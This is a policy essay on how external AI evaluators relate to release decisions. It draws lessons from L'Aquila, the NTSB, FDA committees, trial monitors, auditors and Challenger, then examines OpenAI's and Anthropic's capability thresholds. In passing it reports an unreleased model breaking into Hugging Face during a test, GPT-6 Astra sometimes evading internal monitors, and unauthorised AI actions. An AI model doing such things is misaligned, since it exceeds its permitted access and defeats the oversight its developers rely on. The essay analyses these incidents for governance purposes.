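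A recommendation also has to become public to have this effect. Apollo's became public because Anthropic chose to publish it. OpenAI had the contractual right to review METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and a developer with such a right could keep advice against a launch from becoming public. A developer that expects public criticism may not ask for advice, especially if its lawyers think a written warning would count against it in court. A recommendation in favour of release can also make a company less answerable, because its executives can blame the evaluator if the model does harm. An evaluator that advises on releases must accept that its approvals will be on record too.

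Evaluators can help hold a company to account without recommending anything. When MPs questioned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on November 30, Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's report, according to Byrne's transcript. Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee behind the inquiry, presumably meant METR's October study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. He could raise the matter because METR had published a list of the important evidence it was not free to discuss. Some safety fields go further and require whoever receives advice to reply to it.

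### The committee's answer, and the government's

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on November 18, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with research and academic institutions informing them. This would leave the decision to a public authority, as the accountability argument calls for. The committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats.

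The committee identified ten gaps in British arrangements and made recommendations for closing each one. Closing three of them together would change what an evaluator has to say. Britain has no definition of acceptable harms and no risk thresholds. It has no independent verification of developers' safety claims. The government has no power to restrict or halt the deployment of a model. The committee also wants developers to produce evidence of safety before release and to report incidents, and it suggests giving them a statutory duty to prevent harm.

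If the government closed those three gaps, ministers would set a limit, evaluators would check whether a model was within it, and ministers could stop a model that was not. An evaluator could then judge a model against that limit without giving its own view of how much risk is too much. The committee pointed out that the voluntary system does not guarantee any action when the public assessment of a model differs from the company's. Today, a developer can launch a model even if the institute reports that it is more dangerous than the developer believes.

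The committee's plan has at least two difficulties. One is that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and the committee acknowledges that they are beyond Britain's jurisdiction. No single government is accountable to everyone a model might harm. Parliament could presumably keep a model off the British market, but it could not stop an American company from selling it elsewhere to someone who then attacked a British hospital.

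The other difficulty is that ministers don't know enough to write a technical limit and would probably ask the institute to draft it. Something like this is already happening. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 summit, in Miami. If governments adopted them, the institute might test models against limits it had largely written itself. Ministers would still be answerable for the limits, but only if they understood them well enough to defend or change them.

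The government's formal response is due by about January 18, 2027, because it normally has two months to reply to a Commons committee. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) gives the same two-month period for a reply to that report. In a September letter to Byrne, before the inquiry's first hearing, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

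Burnham's remarks on November 30 come closest so far to an answer. He proposed four principles for an international agreement: humans should keep control of AI and be able to intervene, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve good ends and stay out of the hands of bad actors. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Byrne told him that the principles echoed many of those in the report, and the one on independent checking clearly does. But none of the four, as the government published them, mentions a risk threshold or a power to halt a particular model. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation.

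Burnham said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", and his use of the institute's letter fits that view. In the passages he read to MPs, the directors assessed the risk but did not recommend a policy. They believed, while remaining highly uncertain, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham drew his own conclusions and defended them to MPs. He also told them that he had taken considerable advice before speaking and that his intervention had come partly from the institute. A prime minister who shares the credit for a warning with advisers might as easily share the blame with them if it proved wrong.

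### The NSA director's two roles

In the United States, Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary system of early government access to "covered" AI models. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for which models are covered and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, October 9, 2026) criticises this as "a concentration of authority with no outside validation". Liu worries mainly that nobody with the right expertise could catch the agency's mistakes.

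The arrangement also makes the director harder to hold to account. When one body sets a threshold and another tests against it, an outsider can ask whether the tester applied the threshold correctly. Here, a director who disliked a result could change the threshold, and because the threshold is classified, the public would not know. Unlike METR, the director answers to the president and to the intelligence committees of Congress, but those committees would need technical help to judge whether a classification was sound or chosen for convenience.

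The stakes are limited for now because calling a model "covered" leads only to a voluntary request for early access and does not block its release. But if Congress later required a licence for covered models, the director would both set the rule and decide each case under it.

Liu proposes using outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already hold security clearances and have worked with the agencies involved. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud computing services under the FedRAMP programme. Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access, since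 the order contains none.

This would be an improvement, though the assessors would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint them. They would probably be good at finding a technical error in a benchmark but less willing to object if the department wanted a particular answer.

### The L'Aquila trial

The trial that followed an earthquake in the Italian city of L'Aquila is the best-known case of a court holding experts responsible for what they told the public. Prosecutors accused the experts of assessing the risk poorly and giving the public incomplete and contradictory information about it, though people often remember the charge as failing to predict the earthquake.

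By March 2009, small tremors had shaken the area around L'Aquila for months. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, was alarming residents by predicting a large earthquake from measurements of radon gas. On March 30, after a magnitude 4.1 tremor, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, Guido Bertolaso, arranged for the country's leading experts to meet in L'Aquila the next day. In a telephone call that investigators recorded for another inquiry, he told a regional official that the meeting was more of a "media operation". He said the experts would say that a hundred small tremors were better than silence because they released energy.

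The experts met for about an hour. According to the minutes, the seismologist Enzo Boschi considered a repeat of the city's great earthquake of 1703 unlikely in the short term but could not rule it out. That judgment was defensible, because most swarms of small tremors end without a large earthquake, although a swarm makes one more likely than usual.

Residents heard a different message. In a television interview recorded before the meeting began, Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, said that scientists regarded the situation as favourable because the tremors were continuously discharging energy. When the interviewer asked whether people should relax with a glass of wine, he agreed.

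The claim about energy was wrong. An earthquake releases about 32 times as much energy as one a full magnitude smaller, so roughly 2,000 tremors of magnitude 4.1 would release as much as one earthquake of magnitude 6.3. An earthquake of that size struck at 3:32 a.m. on April 6 and killed 309 people.

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers with manslaughter, accusing them of assessing the risk superficially and giving the public incomplete and contradictory information that persuaded some residents to stay indoors. Families in L'Aquila had traditionally left their houses after a strong tremor and spent the night in a square or a car. In "Scientists on Trial: At Fault?" (2011), Stephen Hall described Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon whose father had always taken the family outside. Vittorini's own family stayed home after two tremors in the hours before the earthquake,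 partly because of the official reassurance, and his wife and daughter died.

In October 2012 a judge convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutors had requested. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists and engineers in November 2014. It held, in essence, that their scientific opinions were sound and that the reassurance was De Bernardinis's own. It upheld his conviction for some of the deaths but reduced his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed both outcomes a year later, and a court acquitted Bertolaso in a separate trial in 2016.

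The appeal judgment divides responsibility sensibly. Experts should answer for the honesty and competence of their assessment, and whoever turns it into public advice should answer for the advice. The first court had come close to making the experts answer for the outcome.

Even so, the scientists' conduct is hard to defend completely. De Bernardinis had attributed the claim about energy to the scientific community, and in the six days before the earthquake none of the scientists corrected it prominently enough for residents to notice. An AI evaluator would be in a similar position if it reported that it "could not rule out" a danger and the developer then announced that outside experts had found the model safe. If a contract prevented the evaluator from correcting the developer, the evaluator should have foreseen the problem before signing.

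The reassurance also hid a choice that residents could have made for themselves. If the chance of a large earthquake that week had been one in 500, officials would have had good reason not to evacuate a city of about 70,000 people, but a family in an old stone house might reasonably have spent a few cold nights in the car. "Unlikely, but we cannot rule it out" was compatible with both decisions. By telling people to relax, De Bernardinis applied the threshold for evacuating a city to families who could have protected themselves with little effort. Such reassurance is a recommendation to carry on as normal, and it needs the same justification as a recommendation to stop.

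The case therefore gives some support to both sides of the dispute about evaluators. Experts who only report findings can avoid endorsing reassurance that the evidence does not support. But the scientists gave no practical advice, which left an official who understood the science poorly to reassure residents. If the scientists had told residents that a large earthquake was unlikely but could not be ruled out, and that people in weak buildings should sleep elsewhere after a strong tremor, the official would have found it much harder to reassure them.

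The first verdict also affected experts who had nothing to do with the case. Luciano Maiani, the physicist who by then chaired the national risk commission, resigned the next day, saying its members could not work calmly under such conditions. In January 2013 officials warned towns in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany that more shocks might follow a recent earthquake. Thousands of people spent the night outdoors, but no large earthquake came. The warning may still have been right, since a night outdoors does little harm, and fear of prosecution may have had nothing to do with it. But experts who can go to prison for reassuring people and face no penalty for a false alarm have a reason to warn too often, the same one Sherman Kent saw in intelligence analysts.

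## How other safety fields divide findings, advice and decisions

After the L'Aquila earthquake, Italian courts had to work out who had been responsible for assessing the risk and who for advising residents. Some fields settle this beforehand, by law or by contract. Accident investigators, drug committees, trial monitors and auditors all assess something that someone else decides on. They differ in how far they go beyond reporting findings, and they have worked this way long enough to leave a record.

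### Accident investigators who recommend but cannot enforce

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and the more serious rail, road, marine and pipeline accidents. It determines the probable cause and makes recommendations to regulators, manufacturers and operators, but it cannot require anyone to follow them. The board began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, Congress made it independent of the department in 1974 because the department regulates transport, and an accident may reveal faults in the regulation.

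Manufacturers and airlines take part in the board's investigations and supply engineers who know the equipment, but the board writes the analysis and recommendations. It can also subpoena evidence, so a company cannot escape an investigation by withdrawing, whereas any of the developers in METR's Frontier Risk Report could have.

When the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, *Title 49* of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary to reply in writing within 90 days. The reply must say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, and give a timetable for any part it adopts and reasons for any part it refuses. The board then publishes the recommendation and the reply. A duty to follow a recommendation or give reasons for not doing so is known as "comply or explain". In *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*,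 the NTSB also asks companies and other recipients to reply, but this law does not require them to.

An agency can reply to a recommendation and still reject it. In 2019 the board asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to define "aerial work" in its regulations. The FAA answered that its revised guidance already dealt with the problem and that it would do nothing more. The board disagreed and in 2025 closed the recommendation as "unacceptable action", and both sides' positions and reasons are public.

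The board reports that recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. The rate has hardly changed in decades. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives figures between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. This is a good record for a body with no enforcement power, but it somewhat overstates how well the system works, because the board itself judges whether a response is acceptable and the rate leaves out open recommendations. At the end of 2025, 197 recommendations to the department's agencies and the Coast Guard were open with replies that the board considered unacceptable.

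The rate also varies by recipient. In 2025, the board closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable across all recipients, but for the FAA it closed nine as acceptable and six as unacceptable. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that nearly a quarter of the board's recommendations to the FAA over 25 years had ended in unacceptable action or been replaced by a new recommendation after another crash.

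A regulator can refuse a safety recommendation for decades. In 1969, after a midair collision killed 83 people in Indiana, the board recommended a collision avoidance system for all civil aircraft. The FAA took another two decades to introduce one, and did so only after Congress ordered it to. In 2008 the board also called for ADS-B In, a technology that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and can warn pilots of a conflict, but the FAA did not require it.

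On January 29, 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, told senators that ADS-B In, which receives position data from nearby aircraft, would have given the helicopter crew 48 seconds' warning instead of none, and the airliner's pilots 59 seconds instead of 19.5 (*Oral Testimony before the Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation*, Homendy, 2026).

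The board does not have to weigh the costs of its recommendations, whereas the FAA generally has to weigh costs against benefits before it makes a major rule. Some refusals are therefore reasonable, and an 82% acceptance rate may be healthier than 100%. Cost also helps explain which advice the government takes quickly. In March 2025 the board made two urgent recommendations about helicopter traffic near the airport, and the Secretary acted on them at once. Fitting a new system to thousands of aircraft is much harder. In July 2026, six months after the board issued 50 recommendations on the collision, Homendy complained that many serious gaps remained. However, WTOP's *NTSB chair urges Congress to implement safety recommendations* (2026) reports that the FAA and the army had agreed to close a helicopter route and to stop relying on pilots to keep apart by sight.

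Unlike Kent's analysts, the NTSB campaigns openly for its advice. In February 2026 it told House leaders that the proposed ALERT Act would leave out many of its recommendations, including the one on ADS-B In. A month later the board said a revised text would address them. The legislators evidently still wanted its technical help, which is some evidence that an investigator can argue for its recommendations without losing its readers. But the board has a statutory role and its own budget, and the people it criticises cannot choose another investigator.

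### Drug committees that vote

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a drug. It can first consult an advisory committee of outside experts and patient and consumer representatives. The committee usually meets in public and votes on a question such as whether the FDA should approve the drug, which is very close to recommending its release. The commissioner has "sole discretion" over what to do next, according to the regulation in FindLaw's *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee*.

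American rules treat advice and information differently. Under eCFR's *Title 21*, an outside committee that provides the FDA with "only information, as contrasted with advice or opinions or recommendations" is not subject to the rules for advisory committees, which require public meetings. A group that reports only findings can therefore work with less scrutiny than one that makes recommendations.

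The FDA also has a duty to explain, though mainly about whether it asks for advice. Before it approves a drug with a new active ingredient, the U.S. Code (2020) requires it to either consult an advisory committee or explain in its letter to the company why it did not. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* reports that the share of approved drugs that went to a committee still fell from 55% in 2010 to 6% in 2021. The FDA can presumably reuse the same explanation each time it decides not to consult one.

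When the FDA does ask, it mostly does what the committee recommends. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 meetings between 2010 and 2021 and found that the agency's actions matched 88% of the votes. For new drugs, the result depends on when one checks:

| | FDA approved after a positive vote | FDA did not approve after a negative vote |
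|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 58 of 66 (88%) |
| By November 30, 2022 | 142 of 147 (97%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

(The second row omits eight votes that a later vote on the same drug replaced.)

The FDA mostly doesn't overrule negative votes directly, although the second row could suggest that it overrules a third of them. Among drugs that it eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one, long enough for companies to produce new evidence. But the agency seldom asked the committee to look at that evidence, so a committee that had advised against a drug usually had no chance to change its mind. Similarly, Apollo Research never retested Claude Opus 4.

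This agreement also doesn't show that committees influence the FDA. Unrelated votes and decisions would still have matched about 62% of the time, because both were usually positive. The agreement above that level could mean that committees persuade the FDA, that they predict what it would have done anyway, or, as Daval and colleagues suggest, that the agency organises meetings to favour the answer it wants.

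The FDA has debated for several years whether its advisory committees should vote. In 2021 it approved Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after an advisory committee voted almost unanimously against it. Robert Califf, who became commissioner the next year, wanted to move away from "gladiator votes" and towards discussion, according to Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?*. An official quoted in RAPS's *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committees* supported voting because companies hear "what they want to hear" in meetings with reviewers, and a vote leaves them much less room to do so.

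Members of the FDA's cancer drug committee rarely described yes-or-no votes as difficult, although one objection to such votes is that they force people with mixed views to pick a side. Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues (2025), in *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*, read 990 statements in which members explained their votes, and 9.3% of the statements described the choice as difficult. Members expressed difficulty about 4% of the time when the FDA asked directly whether it should approve a drug, and about 9% when it asked whether the benefits outweighed the risks. One member thought a drug worked and deserved approval but hated having to vote on its benefits and risks.

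This result suggests that a recommendation isn't always harder to make than a risk judgment. Members may find the direct question easier because they can consider everything at once, including how badly patients need a treatment. Their answers to it aren't necessarily better, though, and the study covers only one committee, in a field with a long tradition of randomised trials.

FDA advisory committees nearly stopped meeting in 2025. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reports that new leaders curtailed them that spring, and that in September George Tidmarsh, then in charge of drug reviews, said he would rather have them study how to evaluate a class of drugs than vote on a single one. The equivalent for AI would be recommending evaluation methods instead of recommending whether to release a model. *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer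 Meetings in 2025* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies counted seven meetings that year and found that the FDA went against three of the votes, compared with 16% of votes from 2020 to 2024. With so few meetings, the increase could be due to chance; at the old rate, three or more disagreements in seven would happen about 9% of the time.

The meetings resumed after those leaders left. In June 2026 a committee unanimously backed a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA had refused to review in February. The following month, narrow majorities endorsed wider use of four peptides that the agency had restricted over safety concerns, despite a lack of substantial evidence for them, as Fidler (2026) reports in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had promoted such products. Whoever appoints a committee has some control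 over its advice, though these votes don't show that anyone chose members for their opinions. BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms but to what end* found that the committee on gene therapies had only four standing members that July, and that the FDA could wait until two days before a meeting to name everyone taking part.

### Trial monitors who advise without showing the data

In most large trials of a new treatment, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting it. A data monitoring committee, made up of a few doctors and statisticians, sees the results for each group during the trial and checks whether the treatment is killing people. The committee advises the sponsor, usually a company or a public research body, to continue, change or stop the trial, and the sponsor decides.

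The committee normally gives its recommendation and keeps the findings confidential. If the sponsor learned that the treatment was slightly ahead, it might change the trial to protect the lead, and doctors might stop enrolling patients. An evaluator who reports only findings does the reverse. The committee's approach works partly because the secrecy is temporary. Once the trial ends, researchers can publish the data and others can check whether the advice was sensible. Much of the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's October 2026 report has no set release date.

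The sponsor and the committee usually agree on a stopping rule before anyone sees results. Suppose a trial gives half its patients a heart drug and half a placebo, and is due to end when 400 patients have died. The committee looks at the results after every 100 deaths. If the drug does nothing, each death is equally likely to be in either group, and after 100 deaths there is only about a 5% chance of a gap as large as 60 to 40. By the usual convention, a gap that large would count as a real effect.

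But the committee will look four times, and each look gives chance another opportunity. If the committee stopped whenever the gap passed the usual 5% test, a useless drug would appear to help or to harm in about 12.6% of such trials. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a rule in 1979 that holds this to 5%. In this trial it requires roughly the same gap at every look, a little over 40 deaths:

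| Deaths so far | Smallest gap that passes the usual 5% test | Smallest gap that stops the trial under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 to 40 | 71 to 29 |
| 200 | 114 to 86 | 121 to 79 |
| 300 | 167 to 133 | 171 to 129 |
| 400 | 220 to 180 | 221 to 179 |

The rule is very demanding early on and almost the same as the ordinary test at the end. After 200 deaths, 120 on placebo and 80 on the drug would not be enough to stop the trial, although a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 200 trials. Continuing would probably lead to more deaths among placebo patients, but it would provide firmer knowledge about the drug for everyone who might take it later. Accepting that trade-off is a value judgment, which the sponsor and the committee make before they know whom it will favour. Most committees treat the rule as a guide, and many trials use a less demanding rule for signs of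 harm.

In the 1980s, American doctors widely prescribed encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared the drugs with a placebo. By spring 1989, 56 of the 730 patients taking them had died, against 22 of the 725 taking the placebo. The trial's monitoring committee recommended stopping both drugs, and the researchers stopped them.

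Trials that stop early for benefit exaggerate that benefit, even when stopping is the right decision, because they tend to stop when their results happen to look unusually good. Dirk Bassler and colleagues (2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 that had asked the same questions and run to completion. The relative risks in the trials that stopped early were on average 0.71 times those in the completed trials. If the completed trials found that a drug cut deaths by 20%, the ones that stopped early would typically have reported a cut of about 43%.

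A monitoring committee can also correct a sponsor in public, though it rarely has to. On March 22, 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in an American trial. The committee told the company and the government it was concerned that the announcement relied on outdated data, and a federal institute made the concern public within a day. AstraZeneca published a revised figure of 76% that week. The difference was small, but the committee corrected the record much faster than the scientists at L'Aquila did because it could report directly to a public authority.

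### Auditors who judge the accounts and advise nobody to invest

Of these experts, financial auditors stay closest to the rule against recommendations. An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they fairly present its finances under published accounting standards. The auditor must also warn readers if there is substantial doubt that the company can survive the next year, but does not advise anyone to buy its shares or lend it money.

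This restraint did not keep Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, independent of Enron, an American energy company. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's methods. After Enron complained about him, Andersen took him off its Enron work.

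The standard was sometimes precise. Enron kept debts out of its accounts by placing them in separate partnerships, which the accounting rules of the time allowed only if outside investors put up at least 3% of a partnership's capital and stood to lose it. One partnership, Chewco, failed this test because part of the outsiders' money was not really at risk. Andersen said Enron had hidden this from its auditors. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by $586 million, in accounts that Andersen had approved every year. Enron filed for bankruptcy that December.

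Auditors who give only narrow opinions do not have to defend investment advice. But a client can still influence the opinion, because the auditor has to decide which transactions to examine, what evidence to accept and whether a doubtful case meets the standard. Congress seems to have reached the same conclusion in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring them, and created a board to inspect their work. The Act left the opinion on the accounts much as it was, but added one on the company's internal controls.

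The inspections suggest the problem persists. In 2023 the new board found that 46% of the audits it reviewed lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion on at least one point. The board chooses many of those audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. An audit can also lack evidence even if the accounts are right.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat is a better test of what payment does. Factories there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year study of 473 plants, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) left some plants in this system. Their auditors reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit, while the plants' real emissions were often above it. For the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a sample of their measurements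 repeated. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and their plants went on to pollute less.

The Gujarat auditors made no recommendations. They only reported a number and compared it with a limit, yet many of them falsified the number. The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show whether the pay, the random assignment or the repeat measurements had the largest effect. But it is strong evidence that the choice of who selects and pays an evaluator can distort even a report that contains no advice.

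### The night before the Challenger launch

Independence matters just as much when an expert gives advice. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster. Rubber stiffens in the cold and fills gaps more slowly, and the forecast was below freezing. On the coldest earlier launch, when the seals were at 53°F (12°C), hot gas had leaked past some of them. The engineers recommended waiting until the seals were at least that warm.

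NASA's managers challenged the reasoning because Thiokol's own charts showed damage on a flight at 75°F, so cold was not the only cause. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster programme, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Another manager, George Hardy, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

Thiokol asked for a few minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for waiting. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive present, then told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers, and Thiokol sent NASA a signed recommendation to launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next day, and all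 seven people aboard died.

The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice against launching "to accommodate a major customer". The company was negotiating a new contract with NASA at the time. The officials who made the final launch decision never learned of Thiokol's original advice.

Hardy's promise not to overrule the contractor, Thiokol, probably unintentionally gave its recommendation the force of a veto, so anyone who wanted to launch had to get the recommendation changed. If Thiokol had been free to say no and NASA free to ignore it, the NASA managers would have had to override the advice themselves, and their superiors might have asked why. The reversed recommendation was worse than none because it indicated to those superiors that the people who built the rocket thought it was safe.

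Thiokol's engineers could also have presented their evidence better. Their charts showed the temperatures of flights with damaged seals but not of flights without damage. The commission combined the two and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four of the coldest flights being among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. Presenting that finding clearly might have influenced the launch decision more than the engineers' firm recommendation did. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that people in NASA's culture expected numerical proof and had come to treat damaged seals as normal, so she does not think the managers knowingly gambled with lives.

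An AI evaluator that shows a draft to the developer could come under similar pressure. Corrections are often legitimate, but the evaluator should disclose them. METR did this in its 2025 review of Anthropic, whereas Thiokol didn't disclose its changes.

### Four conditions, and which of them AI evaluation meets

These arrangements differ in whether the experts have an agreed standard to judge against, whether their funder has a stake in the answer, whether anyone has to respond to them, and how often they learn whether they were right.

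| | Agreed standard | Independent funding | Duty to reply | Repeated feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport board | No fixed level of acceptable risk | Yes, from Congress | Yes, for the Secretary of Transportation | Fairly good, since similar accidents recur |
| Drug committees | Yes, with much room for judgment | Yes, but the FDA picks the members | Partial | Good for approved drugs, poor for rejected ones |
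| Trial monitors | Yes, set before the trial | Often not, as the sponsor pays | Depends on the agreement with the sponsor | Good if the trial continues |
| Auditors | Yes, and detailed | No, the client pays | Listed companies generally need a clean opinion | Slow, apart from inspections |
| Thiokol in 1986 | No agreed limit for cold seals | No | No | 24 earlier flights, which managers misread |
| AI evaluators in 2026 | Mostly the developers' own | Mixed | Almost none | Good for narrow findings, poor for catastrophes |

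Five cases cannot show which condition matters most. Still, Andersen had the most detailed standard and failed badly, while the transport board has no fixed standard for its recommendations and does fairly well with secure funding and a guaranteed reply. Trial monitors fit this pattern less well, because companies often pay them, yet they seem to do good work. These fees are usually a small part of the monitors' income, and the monitors agree on the rule before anyone knows what answer the sponsor will want.

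AI evaluators have some standards, but developers set the capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and they do not always share the details. AEF-1, which SecureBio used to check its own conduct, covers how to run an assessment but not how much risk is acceptable.

AI evaluators depend less on the companies they assess for money than auditors do. Taxpayers fund the British institute, and METR takes no money from AI companies, though Anthropic contracted with Apollo for the tests of Claude Opus 4. But the transport board has subpoena power as well as a budget. An evaluator with generous donors but no right to see the next model still depends on the developer, so the condition for AI should probably be both independent funding and guaranteed access.

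A duty to reply is the condition that AI evaluation most clearly lacks. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily answered the advice they got from METR and Apollo. The European Commission can fine a company that refuses its requests, but companies have no equivalent duty to answer recommendations from METR, Apollo or the British institute.

Evaluators get quick feedback on some claims. SecureBio, for example, learned within days that OpenAI's updated model no longer had the weakness it had reported. Judgments about catastrophe are much harder to check. Suppose an evaluator puts the risk of disaster at 1% for each of 50 releases, a rival puts it at 0.1%, and nothing goes wrong. Fifty safe releases would happen about 61% of the time if the evaluator were right and 95% if the rival were, so they would barely help anyone choose between the two estimates. The shuttle's managers took far too much comfort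 from 24 safe returns.

The damaged seals were better feedback than the safe returns. AI has had similar incidents, such as the unauthorised actions that Anthropic and the British institute reported in the summer of 2026. Evaluators could check which of their earlier reports on the same models contained any warning of these actions.

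## Arrangements between bare findings and go/no-go judgments

AI evaluators mostly lack two things that have helped experts in other fields: an agreed standard and someone with a duty to reply. Governments and developers could supply both without handing evaluators the release decision. They could set a threshold in advance for evaluators to test against, have a separate body weigh the evidence, ask for advice that depends on how much risk the reader will accept, or require developers to answer a published recommendation. Any of these would give readers more than test scores, though each can fail in a different way.

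### Thresholds fixed before the test

Before testing, the developer or a legislature sets a threshold for how capable or dangerous a model can be and specifies what must happen if the model crosses it. An evaluator tests the model and reports whether it has crossed the threshold, and the developer then follows the rule. At best, nobody can choose the threshold to suit the result, as with stopping rules in drug trials, and the evaluator doesn't have to weigh the model's benefits against its harms.

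OpenAI's main document of this kind is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. OpenAI pledged to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards for the Critical level.

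GPT-6 Astra was a test of that rule. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that it had. In one expert-led test, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to run commands on the host computer.

OpenAI did slow down, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy, held back its largest planned training run, and introduced monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. It took these steps partly because of Astra and partly because another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI had not been monitoring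 that model because it had underestimated what the model could do, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

It is debatable whether this was the promised halt. Smaller training runs continued, and OpenAI restarted the large one on August 28. OpenAI could argue that it had specified the necessary safeguards by then. But it had expected to revise the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and on August 18 it was still planning to do so. It released Astra on September 3. At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

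The larger weakness is that only half of the rule is precise. An outside evaluator could compare Astra's abilities with the definition of Critical. But the framework permits a release if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI judged that they did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at the launch, reported that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor but could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to. Monitoring was one of the safeguards. Another judge with the same evidence might have found the safeguards insufficient, and the framework contains no number that would settle the matter.

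### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. It dropped that promise on February 24, 2026. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still describes the protections the whole industry should have at each capability threshold, but Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

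Anthropic's reason was that if one careful developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen when it gave up the promise.

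The thresholds had also become hard to apply. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had written that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, and that ruling this out took more subjective judgment than it would like.
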